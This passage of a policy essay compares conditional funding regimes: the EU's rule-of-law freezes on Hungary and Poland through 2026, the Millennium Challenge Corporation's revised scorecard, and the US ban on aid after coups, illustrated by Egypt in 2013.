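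The principle behind this is good, because a target that meets a published list of conditions and then faces new objections from the withholder has no reason to meet the next list. Parliament's lawyers replied that the Commission had assessed the reforms too narrowly and should have considered the wider state of the rule of law in Hungary.

Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advises the judges of the Court of Justice of the EU but does not decide the case, sided mostly with Parliament on 12 February 2026. According to the Court's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026), she agreed that the Commission has discretion when it sets its requirements. She concluded that once it has set them, it may not allow payment until the country has met every one, and that a legislative reform counts only when it is in force and the authorities are applying it.

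In Ćapeta's view, the Commission had allowed payment before some reforms met that standard, without explaining why. She thought it had also failed to properly assess the changes to the Kúria, the appointment of Constitutional Court judges, the obstacles that stopped Hungarian judges from referring questions to the Court of Justice, and other legislation that could cancel out the reforms. The Commission never published its decision, and she thought it owed an explanation to the Hungarian government and also to EU citizens, because the money was the citizens' own.

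So she started from the Commission's premise that a fixed list binds whoever is withholding the money, and concluded that Hungary had not completed the list. She rejected Parliament's claim that the Commission had misused its powers, since Parliament had not substantiated it. Parliament may well be right about the motive, but a motive is hard to prove when the official reasons are plausible.

The Court does not seem to have ruled yet. In August 2026, *Case C-225/24*, a page run by eucrim, a journal of European criminal law, listed Parliament's application and Ćapeta's opinion but no judgment. René Repasi, a member of the European Parliament and professor of EU law, has explained that if the Court annuls the decision, Hungary would have to repay the money or the Commission could deduct it from other payments. Voters have since replaced the government that received the money, so a new government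 that had no part in the release would bear the loss. The Commission might also be able to adopt a new decision based on the reforms Hungary has passed since.

Ćapeta's standard would make it harder for a government to collect money for a law it has only just published. It would also slow down honest reformers, because they can't show that a new appointment procedure works until it has been used a few times.

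### Poland in 2024

Donald Tusk became prime minister of Poland the same day the Commission released Hungary's money. The Commission was also withholding Poland's funds, under the Charter condition and the recovery fund, because the previous Law and Justice government had taken control of much of the judiciary.

On 20 February 2024 Tusk's justice minister, Adam Bodnar, presented an action plan to the other EU governments. He promised bills to rebuild the council that nominates judges, the Constitutional Tribunal, the Supreme Court, the ordinary courts and the prosecution service. Nine days later the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to 137 billion euros, roughly 60 billion of it from the recovery fund. The total was more than thirteen times what the Commission had released to Hungary. The Commission cited the plan, earlier changes to the disciplinary system for judges, and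 the new government's immediate steps. Poland also joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO), which prosecutes crimes against the EU budget.

Most of the plan then stalled. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the previous government, could veto bills or refer them to the Constitutional Tribunal, and Tusk's coalition lacked the votes to override his vetoes. In 2024 parliament passed bills on the judicial council and the Tribunal, and Duda sent them to the Tribunal, whose judges the old majority had chosen. Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice backed, won the presidency in 2025. By the end of that year none of the central bills on the judicial council, the Tribunal or the Supreme Court had become law. Poland kept receiving its money, and the EU had already ended its Article 7 procedure against the country in May 2024.

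The Commission's decisions to release money to Hungary in 2023 and Poland in 2024 are hard to reconcile if the test is whether a country has passed the required laws. Hungary had passed most of them, but few people in Brussels trusted its government to apply them. Brussels did trust Poland's government, although Poland had hardly any new laws. The Commission could argue that a ministry makes a real change when it stops punishing independent judges, and Polish judges did face less pressure. But a minister can quickly reverse a practice, and the next government would inherit the old laws intact.

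Four associations of European judges challenged the Council's approval of Poland's recovery milestones, arguing that the milestones fell short of the Court's rulings on judicial independence. *The key is in the door* (2026), a commentary on the case, describes the preliminary dispute over whether such associations can sue. Advocate General Ćapeta gave an opinion on that question in April 2026. If the associations cannot sue, weak conditions can be challenged in court only by governments and other EU institutions, which may have agreed to them.

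### Hungary changes government

Orbán lost the April 2026 election after 16 years in power. Péter Magyar, a former Orbán ally, led the Tisza party to a two-thirds majority in parliament, the size of majority Orbán had used to rewrite the constitution. Unlike Tusk, Magyar therefore had the votes to enact his plans.

Before the election, both sides had mostly waited. EU diplomats admitted the Commission had avoided tough steps against Hungary because it feared giving Orbán campaign material, according to Liberal.gr's *Ανώτατος σύμβουλος Δικαστηρίου της ΕΕ*.

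On 29 May Magyar and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced an agreement on 16.4 billion euros: 10 billion from the recovery fund, the 4.2 billion left under the conditionality regulation, and 2.2 billion of cohesion money tied to academic freedom. A senior EU official told journalists the same day that the two sides had agreed on conditions but not on payment (Gaal, 2026, *What Hungary must do to receive EU funds frozen under Orban*). Magyar was therefore premature in telling reporters that three weeks had been enough to do what Orbán could not do in three years (Zsiros, 2026, *Hungary unlocks €16.4bn in EU funds after Magyar secures deal with Brussels*).

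Hungary would have lost the 10 billion euros for good after the recovery fund's deadline of 31 August, so the negotiators wanted reforms it could complete in three months. They dropped changes to the pension and tax systems because there was no time for them, but kept the 27 super-milestones. EU officials told Gaal that Hungary would get nothing if it missed any of these, while Zsiros reported that it could lose parts of the money. The agreed investments included railways, the energy grid and 500 million euros for an "AI gigafactory", a large data centre that would provide AI compute.

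Julia Pocze, a legal expert at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels, told Gaal that Tisza had promised proper debate and public consultation on new laws, but that the fast schedule left no time for either. The government had a two-thirds majority and was hurrying bills through parliament so that the EU would certify that it respected the rule of law, which under the conditionality regulation includes transparent and pluralistic lawmaking. Pocze thought the Commission was taking a risk, though its trust would be well placed if Magyar kept his promises. Euronews' *Hungary submits revised EU recovery plan as MEPs demand transparency* (2026) reported in June that members of the European Parliament wanted more information about the agreement.

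EU finance ministers approved the revised recovery plan on 10 July. At the end of August the Hungarian government said it had met all the conditions, and on 9 September it notified the Commission of its remedies under the conditionality regulation. The Commission proposed lifting the measures on 23 September, and the Council agreed by qualified majority on 13 October.

The Council voted 34 days after Hungary's notification, whereas the 2022 suspension took seven and a half months. Lifting measures should probably be quicker, since the country is cooperating and, in this case, the parties had been discussing the reforms since May. But 34 days is still a short time to check whether a new asset declaration system detects wrongdoing.

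The Commission could at least judge the reforms against its old objections. The reforms it credited in September, listed in Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune deblocarea a 4,2 miliarde de euro* (2026), cover all five areas in which the Council had found weaknesses in December 2022. Hungary also joined the EPPO, which Orbán had refused to do and the regulation did not require. The test had not simply become easier over time, since the Commission had turned down a smaller attempt at reform while Orbán was in office. His government amended the rules on the trusts and asked for the related ban to end, but the Commission found that the amendments did not deal with the conflicts of interest on the boards (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches*).

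The Council's vote also allowed universities run by the trusts to sign new grants under Erasmus+, the EU's student exchange programme, and Horizon Europe, its research programme. Six of these universities had challenged the ban in court. According to Infostart's *Kekva* (2026), the EU's General Court rejected their case on 30 September, two weeks before the ban ended, and held that the Council had used its budget powers and had not interfered in education.

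### Why 6.3 billion had become 4.2

More than a billion euros lapsed at the end of 2024, and again at the end of 2025, because suspended commitments can be restored only within two years. Hungary lost about 2.1 billion euros in total, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Ungarn*, which cited the Hungarian news site Telex. The October decision came in time to prevent a third loss at the end of 2026.

The lapses are the closest thing to an automatic trigger in the Hungarian case. Nobody had to propose or vote for them, and Orbán could not trade a veto to prevent them. The recovery fund's August deadline worked the same way. These deadlines probably put more pressure on both governments and the Commission than any assessment did. However, they came from ordinary budget rules unrelated to a government's conduct, and most of the lost 2.1 billion euros would have paid for projects under the next government.

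The Commission is still withholding about 2.2 billion euros over academic freedom, and other sums over the child protection law, asylum rules and certain social policy requirements, according to Portfolio's *Megszületett a várva várt döntés* (2026). Hungary has promised to settle the asylum, child protection and academic freedom issues by the end of 2026. The child protection law is legally the most serious of these. In a 2026 judgment on it, the Court of Justice found for the first time that a member state had breached the EU's founding values themselves, as Sieps' *The Autonomous Role of Article 2 TEU* (2026) explains. The Article 7 procedure that Parliament began against Hungary in 2018 is also still open.

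Hungary is close to receiving its EU recovery money. It submitted its only payment request on 30 September, the last possible day, and on 20 November the Commission accepted 126 of the 127 milestones. The Commission considers the remaining one, a report evaluating how well certain tax rules work, only partly done. According to The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark* (2026), a committee of finance officials from the member states has four weeks to give an opinion, Hungary has two months to comment on the missed milestone, and the Commission may then reduce the payment proportionally. A Commission official expected the reduction to be minimal.

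Very little of the 16.4 billion euros had reached Hungary by the autumn. Between the April election and October, Hungary received 162 billion forints (about 0.4 billion euros) from the EU, and much of that was farm subsidies and money for international cooperation programmes. Origo's *Milliárdok érkezhetnek Magyarországra* (2026) takes these figures from treasury data obtained by another news site, Index, and contrasts them with Magyar's claim in November that he had already brought home about 6,000 billion forints. Origo was close to Orbán's party for years and has an interest in embarrassing Magyar, but it is right to distinguish unfrozen money from money received. The EU pays cohesion money gradually, against invoices for completed work, so lifting a freeze allows a government to spend money and then claim it back.

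### Did the freeze change Hungary?

Magyar campaigned on unlocking the EU money, and he won. Hungary's economy had barely grown in Orbán's last three years, while the money was frozen. The 16.4 billion euros amount to 13 or 14 percent of Hungary's yearly GDP. Spread over a seven-year budget, that is about 2 percent a year, enough for voters to notice in unrepaired hospitals and railways. So the freeze plausibly lost Orbán votes.

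But there were many other reasons to vote against Orbán. Hungary had the highest inflation in the EU in early 2023. Magyar became famous in February 2024, when the president resigned for pardoning a man who had helped cover up sexual abuse at a children's home, and he spent the next two years attacking corruption as a former insider. Any government that has ruled for 16 years, through a pandemic and a war next door, has given people plenty of grievances. Orbán could also use the freeze to his advantage by presenting it as foreign blackmail. The diplomats who wanted to avoid tough steps before the election evidently thought this might work.

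Nobody can know how Hungary's election would have gone without the freeze. Poland's government also lost power while the Commission was withholding the country's money, but two cases are too few to separate the effect of a freeze from voters' ordinary tendency to tire of governments, and the EU did not choose these two at random.

There is better evidence of how the freeze affected governments once they were in office. Orbán's government made changes when money was at stake, including the 2022 anti-corruption laws and the 2023 court reforms, but it generally did as little as it could and kept control of what mattered to it. It chose to lose 2.1 billion euros rather than give up the trusts and the remaining protections for its officials. This may have been a sensible choice for a government that depends on captured institutions to stay in power.

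Magyar's government adopted the whole list in about three months. It had campaigned against corruption, so it probably wanted many of these reforms anyway. But the deadlines affected which laws it passed first, and the conditions gave it a detailed list that the Commission had spent years working out. I think withholding money did little to reform an entrenched government but did a good deal to speed up and shape its successor's reforms.

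Withholding the money also gave Orbán something to demand each time the EU needed his vote. He was blocking aid to Ukraine when governments reduced the amount suspended in December 2022, and he blocked aid again in December 2023. In 2026 both Magyar and EU officials denied any link between the money and Hungary's veto on the next stage of Ukraine's membership talks. The denial is fairly believable, because Magyar kept the veto for the time being and asked for guarantees on the rights of the Hungarian minority in Ukraine.

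### The 2028 to 2034 budget

The conditionality regulation has no end date, but the current Charter condition is part of the rules for 2021 to 2027, and the recovery fund is closing. In July 2025 the Commission proposed replacing much of this with one national plan per country for 2028 to 2034. Each plan would combine cohesion money with farm subsidies, and the EU would pay as the country met milestones, as it does under the recovery fund. Countries would have to respect the Charter and the rule of law to be paid.

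This would put more money at stake, because under the new plans the EU could in principle also withhold farm subsidies, which kept flowing to Hungary throughout the freeze. That would give the Commission more leverage but also put farmers who have no say over the courts at risk. Orbán's government rejected the proposal. The European Parliament wants strong rule-of-law conditions but has objected to the single plans, partly because they would give national governments and the Commission more control at the expense of regions and of Parliament itself. It has also asked for better protection for the people and organisations the money is meant for.

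Under payment by milestone, the Commission would still judge whether each government has done enough, as it did in December 2023. The Court's ruling in C-225/24 could therefore matter more for the next budget than for the 10.2 billion euros, because the judges may settle how strictly the Commission must apply its own conditions. Every government must agree to the overall budget, so any government that expects to be targeted can hold out for weaker conditions before they take effect, as Hungary and Poland tried to do in 2020.

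## The Millennium Challenge Corporation's scorecard

The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC) starts with a scorecard based mostly on other organisations' data, whereas the European Commission built its case against Hungary from audits, contract data and its own reading of the law. Every year the MCC marks each poorer country pass or fail on about twenty indicators and applies a published rule to the results. Few bodies that withhold support base their decisions so closely on a score. But the MCC's board makes the final decision, and the agency can change the test, as it did in 2025.

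President George W. Bush announced the idea for the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC) in 2002, and Congress created the agency in January 2004. Aid donors had long paid governments for promising reforms, and often kept paying when the reforms never came. Bush wanted to reward governments that already met a standard, under three headings that MCC still uses: ruling justly, investing in people and encouraging economic freedom. The first scorecard had 16 indicators. A country had to beat the median of its income group on half the indicators under each heading. It also had to beat the median on control of corruption regardless of its other scores, a requirement called a hard hurdle. MCC did not add a hard hurdle for democracy until fiscal year 2012.

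A country that passes the scorecard can receive a compact, a grant that usually runs for five years and pays for things like roads and power lines. Liberia's first compact was worth 237.8 million dollars and Côte d'Ivoire's 536.7 million, according to MCC's *Programmatic Updates*. Countries that fall short but seem close to passing can get a smaller grant called a threshold program. No country has a legal claim to either, so a government that fails the scorecard misses out on a grant it was never owed, which is probably less painful than losing a share of the EU budget.

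### From the candidate list to the grant

MCC follows the US government's fiscal year, which begins in October. It first lists the candidate countries, which are those that are poor enough and that no other US law bars from aid. It then publishes its criteria, then the scorecards. The board, which the Secretary of State chairs, typically chooses countries in December (MCC's *Selection Process* sets out the steps).

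For fiscal year 2026, 105 countries had low enough incomes to be candidates for MCC funding, but US law barred 17 of them. MCC makes scorecards for all 105 and sorts them into three groups by national income per person: up to $2,155, $2,156 to $4,495, and $4,496 to $7,855. Richer countries tend to score better, so MCC compares each country with others in its income group. On 19 of the 22 indicators, a country passes by scoring above its group's median, so about half of each group fails each of these indicators however well its members govern.

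The median can be a low bar. MCC (2025), in its guide to the indicators, gives the fiscal 2025 median for control of corruption in the middle group as -0.40, on a World Bank scale that runs from about -2.5 to 2.5 and has a world average near zero. A government at -0.35 would have passed despite scoring below the world average. The median also moves, so a government can reduce corruption and still fail because its peers reduced it faster. If a whole group of countries became more autocratic together, a median test would still pass half of them.

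A country that passes the scorecard goes to the board for consideration, and a compact can then take years to sign. The board chose Liberia for a second compact in December 2024. MCC expects to finish designing it by May 2027, take it to the board that September and sign it in December 2027, three years after selection, allAfrica reported. The fiscal 2025 criteria included a sentence providing for the board to re-evaluate a selected country while its compact was in development. MCC dropped that sentence from the 2026 criteria.

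### What MCC changed in October 2025

MCC published new criteria on 3 October 2025, about eleven weeks before the board's vote. *Millennium Challenge Corporation changes country selection criteria* (Saldinger, 2025) described the changes as loosening key criteria, notably on corruption. The table compares MCC's *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) with its *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

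| Rule | Fiscal year 2025 | Fiscal year 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators to pass | 10 of 20 | 11 of 22 |
| Spread across the three headings | At least one pass under each | No such rule |
| Democracy or freedom hurdle | Political Rights above 17 out of 40, or Civil Liberties above 25 out of 60 | Personal Freedom above 25 out of 60 |
| Corruption hurdle | Control of Corruption above the group median | Control of Corruption above the group median, or Government Accountability above 17 out of 40 |
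| Inflation | 15 percent or less | 15 percent or less |
| Weight of the scorecard | "Predominant basis" for selection | "Key factor" |
| Whom the board consults if a country passes only one half of a two-part hurdle | Local and international civil society experts, among others | US embassy officials, other US agencies and other experts |
| What else the board weighs, besides available funds | The chance to reduce poverty and create growth | The chance to advance "America First priorities" and invest in shared prosperity |

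The corruption hurdle became easier because a country now has two ways to pass it. The freedom hurdle arguably became harder, since Personal Freedom is now the only way to pass it and there used to be two. MCC also dropped the indicators for fiscal policy, education spending and immunisation. It added five others, covering business start-ups, market competition, access to international markets, chronic disease and workforce training.

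Chronic disease is an odd replacement for immunisation, because MCC wants its indicators to measure things that governments can influence. The Center for Global Development's *A Quick Look at MCC's New Scorecards* points out that a committed government can raise vaccination rates more easily than it can reduce deaths from heart disease and cancer. If a country fails because its middle-aged citizens smoked for thirty years, the result gives its government little guidance on how to pass next time.

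### Old floors on new data

The floors of 17 and 25 look unchanged, but they used to apply to Freedom House's ratings and now apply to other data. Personal Freedom is the World Bank's Voice and Accountability indicator, which combines up to 22 sources on free expression, free media and citizens' ability to choose their government. To keep the old floor, MCC converted the World Bank's scale to the old one by linear regression:

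Personal Freedom = 16.16 × (Voice and Accountability) + 37.24

A score of 25 therefore corresponds to about -0.76 on the World Bank's scale. The criteria still describe the floor as 25 out of 60, although a country at the top of the World Bank's scale would score about 78.

Government Accountability averages two converted scores. One comes from the TRACE Bribery Risk Matrix, which rates the risk that officials will demand bribes on a scale from 0 (lowest) to 100. The other comes from the political part of the Bertelsmann Transformation Index, in which experts rate elections, the rule of law and similar matters on a scale from 0 to 10.

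Government Accountability = ½ × [(49.78 − 0.525 × TRACE) + (5.48 × Bertelsmann − 11.50)]

Because the two scores are averaged, a better bribery score can make up for a poor democracy score. Suppose a government gets 3.5 from Bertelsmann, which classes scores that low as hard-line autocracy. That converts to 7.7, far below the floor. But if its bribery risk is 40, that converts to 28.8, and the average of 18.2 passes. Such a government would still have to clear the Personal Freedom hurdle, and many would not. The indicator replaced Freedom House's Political Rights score, but a government can now pass it with few political rights.

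Freedom House's ratings still contribute to the scorecard as one of the sources for Voice and Accountability. V-Dem's corruption index also plays a small part, as one of the 24 sources for Control of Corruption.

The World Bank data on the fiscal 2026 scorecard mostly describe 2023, while the board voted in December 2025. El Salvador passed that scorecard. Its parliament had removed the judges of the constitutional chamber in 2021, and in July 2025 it abolished presidential term limits, which could let Nayib Bukele stay in office indefinitely. The data already reflected the 2021 removals, which were not enough to push the country below the floor, but the 2025 change was too recent to be included.

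### Liberia's twelve passes

Liberia is in the poorest income group. In fiscal year 2026 it passed 12 of 22 indicators, one more than it needed. allAfrica's *Liberia Passes MCC 2026 Scorecard* (2026) gives its percentile rank within the group for some of the indicators it failed: 9 for employment opportunity, 20 for natural resource protection, 25 for girls' completion of primary school, 31 for access to credit and 36 for child health. It also failed on workforce training, trade policy, business start-ups, government effectiveness and the rule of law. It passed four of the six indicators for ruling justly, six of the ten for economic freedom and two of the six for investing in people.

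Liberia passed Personal Freedom and both halves of the corruption hurdle, Control of Corruption and Government Accountability, so the looser 2026 rule made no difference to its result. Verity Online News' *Liberia Records Progress in MCC FY2026 Scorecard* puts its Control of Corruption score 0.09 above the median, and Dubawa, a fact-checking organisation, puts its Rule of Law score 0.06 below. The World Bank's margins of error for such estimates are usually wider than either gap, so Liberia could easily have had the opposite result on both. Under the 2025 rules, a slightly lower Control of Corruption estimate would have made it fail the scorecard, but under the 2026 rules it could still have passed the hurdle on Government Accountability.

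Liberia passed 12 of 22 indicators, up from 11 of 20 the year before. Verity Online News presented this as progress, but the share of indicators passed fell slightly from 55 percent. Three of the 12 passes came on indicators that MCC had just added: chronic disease, market competition and international market access. Liberia may well have governed better in the meantime, but the number of passes cannot show it.

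In fiscal year 2022 Liberia passed the hurdles for corruption and democratic rights but still failed overall, because it passed fewer than half the indicators. MCC's *Liberia FY22* shows that one of the indicators it failed was inflation, at 17 percent against a ceiling of 15.

### Who gained

In *The Millennium Challenge Corporation’s New Country Scorecards Discriminate Against Development Impact*, Charles Kenny, an economist at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, lists eleven countries that passed half the indicators but would have failed the old corruption hurdle. Nine of them passed the new scorecard outright: Bolivia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Honduras, Mongolia, Paraguay, Peru, Thailand and Ukraine. None is in the poorest group.

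| Income group | Passed half the indicators | Passed both hurdles | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 50% | 35% | 33% |
| Middle | 53% | 57% | 43% |
| Richest | 66% | 72% | 62% |

Kenny's explanation is that the floor is the same for every country, while scores for freedom and accountability rise with income. The hurdles cut the share of countries that pass by 17 percentage points in the poorest group and by only 4 in the richest. He thinks this defeats the agency's purpose, because a dollar does more good in a poor country, and the poorest countries now have the least chance of getting money.

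His percentages correspond to 46 of 105 countries passing. The year before, 26 of 76 had passed, according to allAfrica. Most of the increase came from Congress widening the pool in December 2024 to include the richest of the three groups, which was not on the earlier scorecards. That group accounts for 18 of the 46 passes, though seven of the 18 also needed MCC's new corruption rule to pass. In the other two groups, 28 of 76 countries passed, two more than the year before.

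How serious Kenny's objection is depends on what the test is for. If MCC wants the most development per dollar, it is perverse to fail countries partly for being poor. If it wants to avoid funding repressive governments, only a fixed floor holds every country to the same standard, and citizens of poor countries need a free press as much as anyone else does. The old Freedom House floors were fixed too, as Kenny acknowledges. It is harder to tell whether poorer countries are in fact less free or whether experts, who rate from impressions, mark them down for being poor, because the correlation between scores and income is compatible with both.

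Kenny did not want the old corruption hurdle back either. In their 2014 paper *Hating on the Hurdle*, he, Casey Dunning and Jonathan Karver argued that the corruption indicator was noisy enough to let in the wrong countries and keep out the right ones, and that it changed slowly, with no clear link to what governments did. They also found little relationship between the indicator and development progress, or between governance scores and the success of aid projects. Kenny thinks the new hurdle indicators share all these faults because they also rest largely on perceptions. He does see one benefit in the change, since nobody can now claim the corruption hurdle is untouchable.

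### Ecuador, and fiscal year 2027

On 17 December 2025 the board selected only Ecuador for a compact, and chose Bolivia and Guatemala for threshold programs. In MCC's *Report on the Selection of Eligible Countries for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the board credits Ecuador with a strong scorecard and a commitment to reforms towards fiscal stability, and describes a compact as a way to show US commitment to the Western Hemisphere.

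Ecuador would have failed under the previous year's corruption rule. The 2026 criteria commit the board to examine closely why a country passes only one half of the new corruption hurdle, but the board did not mention corruption in its published reasons for choosing Ecuador. There is no good evidence that MCC changed the rule to help Ecuador. Eight other countries also benefited, and critics had attacked the old hurdle for a decade. But the administration wanted more partners in Latin America, and after the change it could choose Ecuador without an override, so a search for overrides would miss this case.

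MCC began the next round with its *Millennium Challenge Corporation Candidate Country Report for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 31 August, which raised the income ceiling to 8,105 dollars per person and listed 91 candidates. Peru, one of the nine countries that benefited from the new corruption rule, is no longer on the list. MCC separately listed 13 more countries that US law bars from receiving aid, five of them at least partly because of military coups. The board normally makes its choices in December.

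### When the board departs from the scorecard

The board does not always follow the scorecard. In 2004 it selected Georgia, which was below the median on corruption. Mikheil Saakashvili had come to power months earlier after mass protests against a rigged election, and was dismissing corrupt officials too quickly for the indexes to reflect it. Vietnam met the early criteria, which had no democracy hurdle, but the board did not select it. MCC acknowledges that the board has declined countries that passed. Still, according to the Center for Global Development, the vast majority of countries chosen for compacts in the agency's first two decades had passed.

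Georgia is a good argument for allowing overrides. Its scores reflected the previous government, and a strict rule would have made the new one wait years to qualify. An override is harder to justify when the board's reasons are strategic, and the board seldom has to say which kind of reason it acted on. The 2026 criteria allow it to consider US business opportunities and foreign policy concerns alongside the scores.

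MCC also drops countries for reasons that have little to do with the test. Kenny lists ten countries whose compacts or threshold agreements MCC recently gave up: Cabo Verde, Gambia, Kenya, Lesotho, Malawi, Mauritania, Senegal, Tanzania, Timor-Leste and Togo. A government that reformed for years to qualify can lose the money because US priorities changed.

Once a compact is running, the scorecard matters much less. MCC can stop payments under a separate suspension and termination policy if it concludes that a country has made a significant policy reversal, and it decides case by case.

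| Country | What happened | What MCC did |
|---|---|---|
| Nicaragua | Disputed local elections, November 2008 | Cancelled about 62 million dollars of a 175 million compact |
| Madagascar | Opposition leader took power with army backing, March 2009 | Ended a 110 million compact |
| Malawi | Police killed protesters, July 2011 | Suspended a compact of about 350 million in March 2012 and restored it in June |
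| Mali | Coup, March 2012 | Ended a 461 million compact a few months before it was due to finish |
| Tanzania | Annulled election in Zanzibar, October 2015, and arrests under a new cybercrime law | Stopped work on a second compact of about 470 million in March 2016 |
| Burkina Faso | Coup, January 2022 | Ended a 450 million compact |

The MCC responded most clearly to coups. Mali had already received most of its money, so ending the compact cost it little, as will often happen with five-year grants. In Malawi, as in Hungary, funding resumed under a new leader, after President Bingu wa Mutharika died in April 2012 and his successor, Joyce Banda, reversed several of his policies.

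Benin excluded its opposition by legal means. Under new party registration rules, no opposition party qualified for the parliamentary election in April 2019, so every seat went to supporters of President Patrice Talon. MCC kept its compact with Benin running until June 2023, by which time it totaled 389.2 million dollars, and signed another in December 2022. MCC may have judged that the country's poor would suffer most from a suspension. But a military coup is much easier to act on than an electoral code, and Benin is closer than Mali to the sort of takeover that Scheppele describes.

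### Do governments reform in order to pass?

MCC has long claimed an "MCC effect", in which governments reform in the hope of being chosen. Doug Johnson and Tristan Zajonc tested this claim in a 2006 Harvard working paper. They compared countries that could qualify with countries that could not, before and after MCC's creation. Allowing for general trends, they found that potential recipients improved about 25 percent more indicators after MCC existed than before. They had only a few years of data, and their measure counted small and large improvements equally.

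Hannes Öhler, Peter Nunnenkamp and Axel Dreher (2012), in *Does Conditionality Work?*, looked only at corruption. They used several layers of comparison between countries and periods to remove trends unrelated to MCC. Countries that stood to gain improved on corruption soon after Bush's announcement, before MCC had paid out any money, but the effect then faded. They suspected that governments lost interest as the timing and amount of the money became less clear. This is plausible, but the corruption scores are based largely on perceptions, and experts who knew that a government was seeking MCC money may have rated it more favorably.

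Bradley Parks and Zachary Rice surveyed 640 policymakers and practitioners in 100 poorer countries for AidData, a research lab at the College of William & Mary, and published the results in 2013. Respondents tended to rate MCC's eligibility criteria as influential compared with other outside assessments. The survey may overstate that influence, because people who deal with American donors are more likely to respond and have reasons to be polite about those donors. Officials may also credit an outside test for reforms they wanted anyway.

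Together, the studies make it fairly likely that some governments reformed to qualify, especially early on. The effect probably depends on being near the passing score, since a government far below it has little to gain from a slight improvement. The delay in the data must also weaken the effect. If a government cleaned up its customs service in 2025, the change would first appear in the World Bank scores on roughly the fiscal 2028 scorecard, in time for a board vote at the end of 2027, possibly after the next election.

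The three studies measure whether governments improve to win a reward. None tests whether the prospect of losing a compact stops a leader who is trying to stay in power, which is a different decision because the leader is weighing a few hundred million dollars for roads against indefinite rule.

### Offices that look after the score

Liberia's finance ministry has an MCC Eligibility Office. In October 2026 it held a four-day retreat in Nimba County on "Liberia's Pathway from Scorecard to MCC Compact Eligibility", where officials and others discussed national priorities and how ministries should coordinate, according to allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026). Sierra Leone has had a similar unit. Such an office can do honest work by finding out why the country fails on child health, pressing the responsible ministry, or correcting outdated figures that an international agency still uses. It also gives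 a government staff whose job is to improve the score. Some of the indicators use statistics that governments supply themselves, and governments have falsified figures under other schemes.

Liberia's finance minister, Augustine Kpehe Ngafuan, said that if the country had failed in 2025 it would have been "case closed", because the board would not have opened its file, The Liberian Post reported. He also confirmed that MCC had sent his government a confidential copy of the scorecard before publication, according to New Republic Liberia's *not the end but the beginning* (2025). An early look lets a government catch mistakes and prepare its own account of the result.

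Liberian officials overstated the result anyway. One at the transit authority claimed that the country had passed Rule of Law, which it had failed by 0.06. According to Local Voices Liberia's *Misleading*, Patrick Honnah, a telecommunications commissioner, made the same claim and added that Liberia had passed Fiscal Policy for the first time since 2007. MCC had removed Fiscal Policy from the scorecard that year. Liberian fact-checkers could refute both officials because MCC publishes every country's scores. The anti-corruption group CENTAL warned that it would take more than "speeches, promises, or scorecard passes" to deal with corruption in Liberia, allAfrica reported.

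## The US ban on aid after a coup

MCC's board decides case by case whether to end a grant after a coup. Congress allowed less discretion over much of the rest of US aid. Section 7008 of the yearly act that funds foreign aid bans direct aid to a government once a country's "duly elected head of government is deposed by military coup d'etat or decree" or by a coup "in which the military plays a decisive role". The ban requires no score, proposal or vote, so as written it is very close to an automatic trigger.

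The ban first applied only to El Salvador, where Congress feared a coup. The appropriations act for fiscal year 1985 barred aid to the country if a military coup or decree deposed its elected president, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022), which does policy research for members of Congress. Congress later extended the rule to every country.

### What stops, and what continues

Section 7008 covers economic aid, military aid, money for multilateral bodies, and export and investment support, but only if the money would go directly to the government. Aid that supports elections or a transition to democracy is exempt. Congress has also allowed some kinds of aid to continue regardless of other laws, including humanitarian relief, some health programmes, counterterrorism, drug enforcement and education. It has made similar exceptions for particular countries, including Egypt,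 Burma, Sudan and Syria. Officials can sometimes continue a programme by redesigning it or running it through a charity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025), the main practical effect is to stop the State Department's military aid, usually along with the Pentagon's programmes for training and equipping foreign forces.

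Until fiscal year 2023 the ban had no waiver, and aid could resume only after the Secretary of State certified that a democratically elected government had taken office. The Secretary can now exempt one programme at a time by certifying to Congress that doing so is in the national security interest. The State Department first used the waiver in 2024, to keep helping Gabon with maritime security after a coup there.

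Section 7008 is part of a spending act, so Congress has to renew it every year. The fiscal 2026 text that the House passed in January contained the same ban and waiver, and President Trump signed that year's combined act on 3 February. A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* (2026). The House's bill for fiscal 2027, *H.R. 8595*, keeps the ban.

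### Egypt in 2013

On 3 July 2013, after days of mass protests, the Egyptian army removed President Mohamed Morsi, who had won a competitive election a year earlier. It suspended the constitution and installed an interim president. The United States was giving Egypt about $1.3 billion a year in military aid, most of which Egypt spent on American weapons. Section 7008 had no waiver at the time, so a finding that this was a coup would have stopped the aid until an elected government took office.

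The Obama administration announced in late July that the law did not require it to decide whether a coup had taken place, and that deciding would not serve the national interest. The State Department never issued a finding.

The administration was relying on a gap in the clause. Read literally, Section 7008 bans the spending once a coup has happened, whether or not any official has acknowledged it. But the clause does not say who decides whether a coup has happened, and it sets no deadline or format for a finding. That leaves the decision to the same officials who would have to stop paying. Someone who disagreed would have had to persuade a court to overrule the executive on a question of foreign policy, or persuade Congress to pass another law. Congress showed little interest in doing so, and on 31 July the Senate voted 86 to 13 against an amendment that would have taken the aid away from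 Egypt.

In October 2013, two months after security forces killed at least 800 protesters in Cairo in one day, the administration did withhold some aid: fighter jets, helicopters, tank parts and $260 million in cash. In March 2015, it agreed to release the weapons it was still withholding. By then Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the general who led the coup, had become president with about 97 percent of the vote.

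From fiscal year 2014 onward, Congress allowed aid to Egypt, with conditions, despite other laws. This exception covered only one country, but Congress at least voted on it in public. The State Department had reached the same result by not saying whether a coup had occurred.

### Niger in 2023

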